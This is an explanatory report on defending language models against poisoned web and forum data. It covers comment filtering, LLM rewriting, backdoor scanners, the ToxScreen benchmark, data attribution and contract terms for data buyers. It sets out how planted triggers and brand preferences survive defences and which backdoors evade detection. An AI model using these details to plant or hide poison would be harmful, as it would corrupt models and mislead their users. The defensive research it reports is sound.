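The most developed credibility signal is Wikimedia Enterprise's estimate of how likely editors are to undo a change. But because the estimate predicts what editors will do, it misses the bad changes that they miss. Even a perfect forecast of early reversals would have rated Zhemao's ten-year hoax as safe.

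### Handling comments, sources and copies differently

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to the way developers process crawled pages. All three are proposals that they did not test.

Under their first proposal, software would separate visitors' comments from the main text of a page, then drop the comments or filter them by their own rules. A good article would then no longer help a planted comment pass the quality filter. Dropping comments would remove little of value from a news site but nearly everything from a forum. Developers who process each Reddit comment as a separate document, as *Dolma*'s builders did, already score each comment on its own.

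The second proposal gives less weight to pages where visitors can post without an account. If about 3.4% of pages have comments and 23% of those let anyone post, the rule would affect roughly 0.8% of pages. Hu and colleagues also list using trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text as possible defences. A buyer could easily misapply this idea by treating every licensed source as trusted. Reddit requires an account but not a real name, so that buyer would give the Tarnbrook advertisement more weight than a plumber's own website.

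The third proposal compares successive copies of the same page and flags those that have gained new user-written text. On a forum this would flag every active thread. A stricter version, which keeps only material that hasn't changed, can discard a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues tested one on a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018, using a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and almost certainly changes if the file does. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. The rule would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, many of which had probably just been resized or saved again. Comparing the text of a single post in a feed should produce far fewer false alarms, because changes to menus and page layouts wouldn't affect it.

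Carlini and colleagues also mention trusting material only if it appears on many different websites. This check would accept the advice to replace a worn washer and reject the praise of Tarnbrook, unless the firm posted it widely. It would also reject one person's useful discovery about an obscure boiler, and such first-hand knowledge is a large part of what buyers of forum data pay for.

### Rewriting text before training

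Rewriting web text with a language model can also destroy planted text. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed all their filters, using a model to paraphrase them in paragraphs of at most 225 words. The table gives the results for all four kinds of planted text.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Pages tested | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by garbled characters | The trigger and the garbled text | 257 | 1.2% |
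| Trigger followed by a repeat of the user's question | The repeated words | 310 | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by an answer to a harmful request | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

The harmful answers themselves survived in 70.0% of the pages, usually without the trigger.

The test used one rewriting model and one instruction, and it measured what was left in the text, not how a model trained on that text behaved. Layout might also matter, because only 34.3% of the company claims kept their question-and-answer format, and in the same researchers' training experiments the largest model kept no measurable preference from plain text after fine-tuning. Rewriting might therefore weaken planted preferences by more than one would expect from the 65.3% figure, although the differences between formats were small enough to be noise.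 A rewriter that turns threads into flashcards, as the Olmo 3 team did with Reddit posts, instead puts everything into questions and answers.

Graf and colleagues didn't measure how much useful data is lost in rewriting. The developer has to run a model over every paragraph, and the rewritten text loses some of the human phrasing that made the forum worth buying. A developer could also tell the rewriter to leave out product recommendations. That would probably remove more advertising, but it would also remove honest customers' opinions.

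Rewriting has also failed against a subtler attack on fine-tuning data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poison in instruction data written by a language model survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every answer. Audits of the trained model sometimes detected the poison. The study's main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which is very different from a few planted posts in a forum feed.

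### Searching a trained model for backdoors

A developer who missed the planted text can still look for its effects. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour:

1. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of text that it has memorised. Poisoned examples often turn up among them.
2. It picks out short strings from those fragments as possible triggers.
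3. It runs the model on each string and ranks the strings by two typical signs of a trigger. The model concentrates on the string almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable.

Partial triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. Microsoft tested it on models of 270M to 14B parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which differs from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

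The scanner needs the model's files, which a developer has but an outside customer of ChatGPT doesn't. It also depends on the model leaking its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Triggers based on a topic or tone seem much harder to find this way than fixed phrases.

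The largest benchmark, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned backdoors into roughly 800 versions of six open models, from 1B to 70B parameters. It assumed a defender who has the model and knows which kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. The simplest search tried about 24,000 random tokens and measured how often each one set off the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had included the trigger among the tokens to be tested, which a real defender couldn't do. Search methods that build a trigger step by step never found it, and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

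Strings other than the planted trigger can also cause the behaviour. In one poisoned model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random tokens tested made it call harmful requests safe, so the trigger didn't stand out. Hughes and colleagues could filter out many of these false hits by measuring how each string affected the model's internal refusal mechanism, but no method found every backdoor. Most of their models were fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned. A forum campaign could poison only a much smaller share of pretraining data, and the traces may be fainter.

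The Tarnbrook case most resembles an attack in the same benchmark that has no trigger phrase. Models learned to speak badly of a named person, and did so in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues consider this the hardest attack to notice, because searching through possible phrases won't reveal it to someone who doesn't already suspect that he is the target. A developer could ask about thousands of pairs of brands with the names swapped, much as Graf and colleagues did to measure preferences. This would show which brands the model favours, but not whether the preference came from planted content or an honest consensus among plumbers.

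Removing a planted behaviour is harder than finding it. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads from the poisoned models, the success rate of a backdoor against refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept roughly three-quarters of their score on the exam-style test MMLU. For planted negative sentiment, general ability fell about as much as the attack's success did. Further training on clean text does less damage, but in tests by Souly and colleagues it weakened a backdoor only slowly.

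Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what command-running agents do, since nobody can guarantee clean data. A monitor can block an agent from downloading an unknown script, whatever caused the attempt. When a chatbot recommends a washer, there is no comparable action to block.

### Tracing an odd behaviour to its source

If testers notice that a model recommends Tarnbrook unusually often, the developer can search its stored training data for the name. Good provenance records make this search much more useful because they can show whether forty recommendations came from accounts that all joined in the same week or were spread over ten years. If the developer has thrown away the account names and dates, the text alone may not show whether the recommendations were planted.

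Data attribution tries to estimate which training examples influenced an output, without needing a name to search for. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces unwanted answers to individual training documents and phrases within them by comparing the model's internal signals. According to the paper, existing attribution methods scale poorly to modern models.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) checks its results by experiment. It looks for the training examples that best match a change in a model's behaviour, then retrains with modified data to see whether the behaviour weakens. This is strong evidence, but the example concerned post-training, where datasets are far smaller and retraining takes much less compute than in pretraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively valuable for pretraining because it can explain why some examples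 matter. A developer could use these explanations to improve the filters for the next model, but the current model would keep any preference it had learned.

### Contract terms a buyer could ask for

Reddit notifies licensees when users delete their posts, which is the closest documented arrangement to a protection for the buyer. The other terms here are suggestions that don't appear in the known public documents.

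The most useful thing a platform could provide would be a notice for every post that moderators or spam software remove, with the reason and the time. Without these notices, a buyer who waits a week before using new posts has to fetch each one again to see whether it is still up. The platform could also agree to report any coordinated campaign it discovers and the accounts involved, so that the buyer can find the campaign's posts in data it already holds.

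A warranty that real people wrote every post would be attractive but hard to honour on a site with anonymous accounts. Warranties about the platform's own work would be easier to check, such as a promise to remove reported spam within a set time and not to send the buyer posts it has already removed. Volunteers say that Stack Exchange has put junk rows into some of its public dumps, so a buyer of its text might also want a promise that the paid feed contains none of them.

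Audit rights would let the buyer pick delivered posts at random and have the platform investigate the accounts behind them, using log-in records that only the platform holds. If an audit of 1,000 posts found no planted ones, the buyer could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 0.3%. Reddit users added 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, so a share below 0.3% could still mean up to 6.6 million planted items. An audit of this size can reveal a feed full of advertising but would almost certainly miss a campaign of 250 posts.
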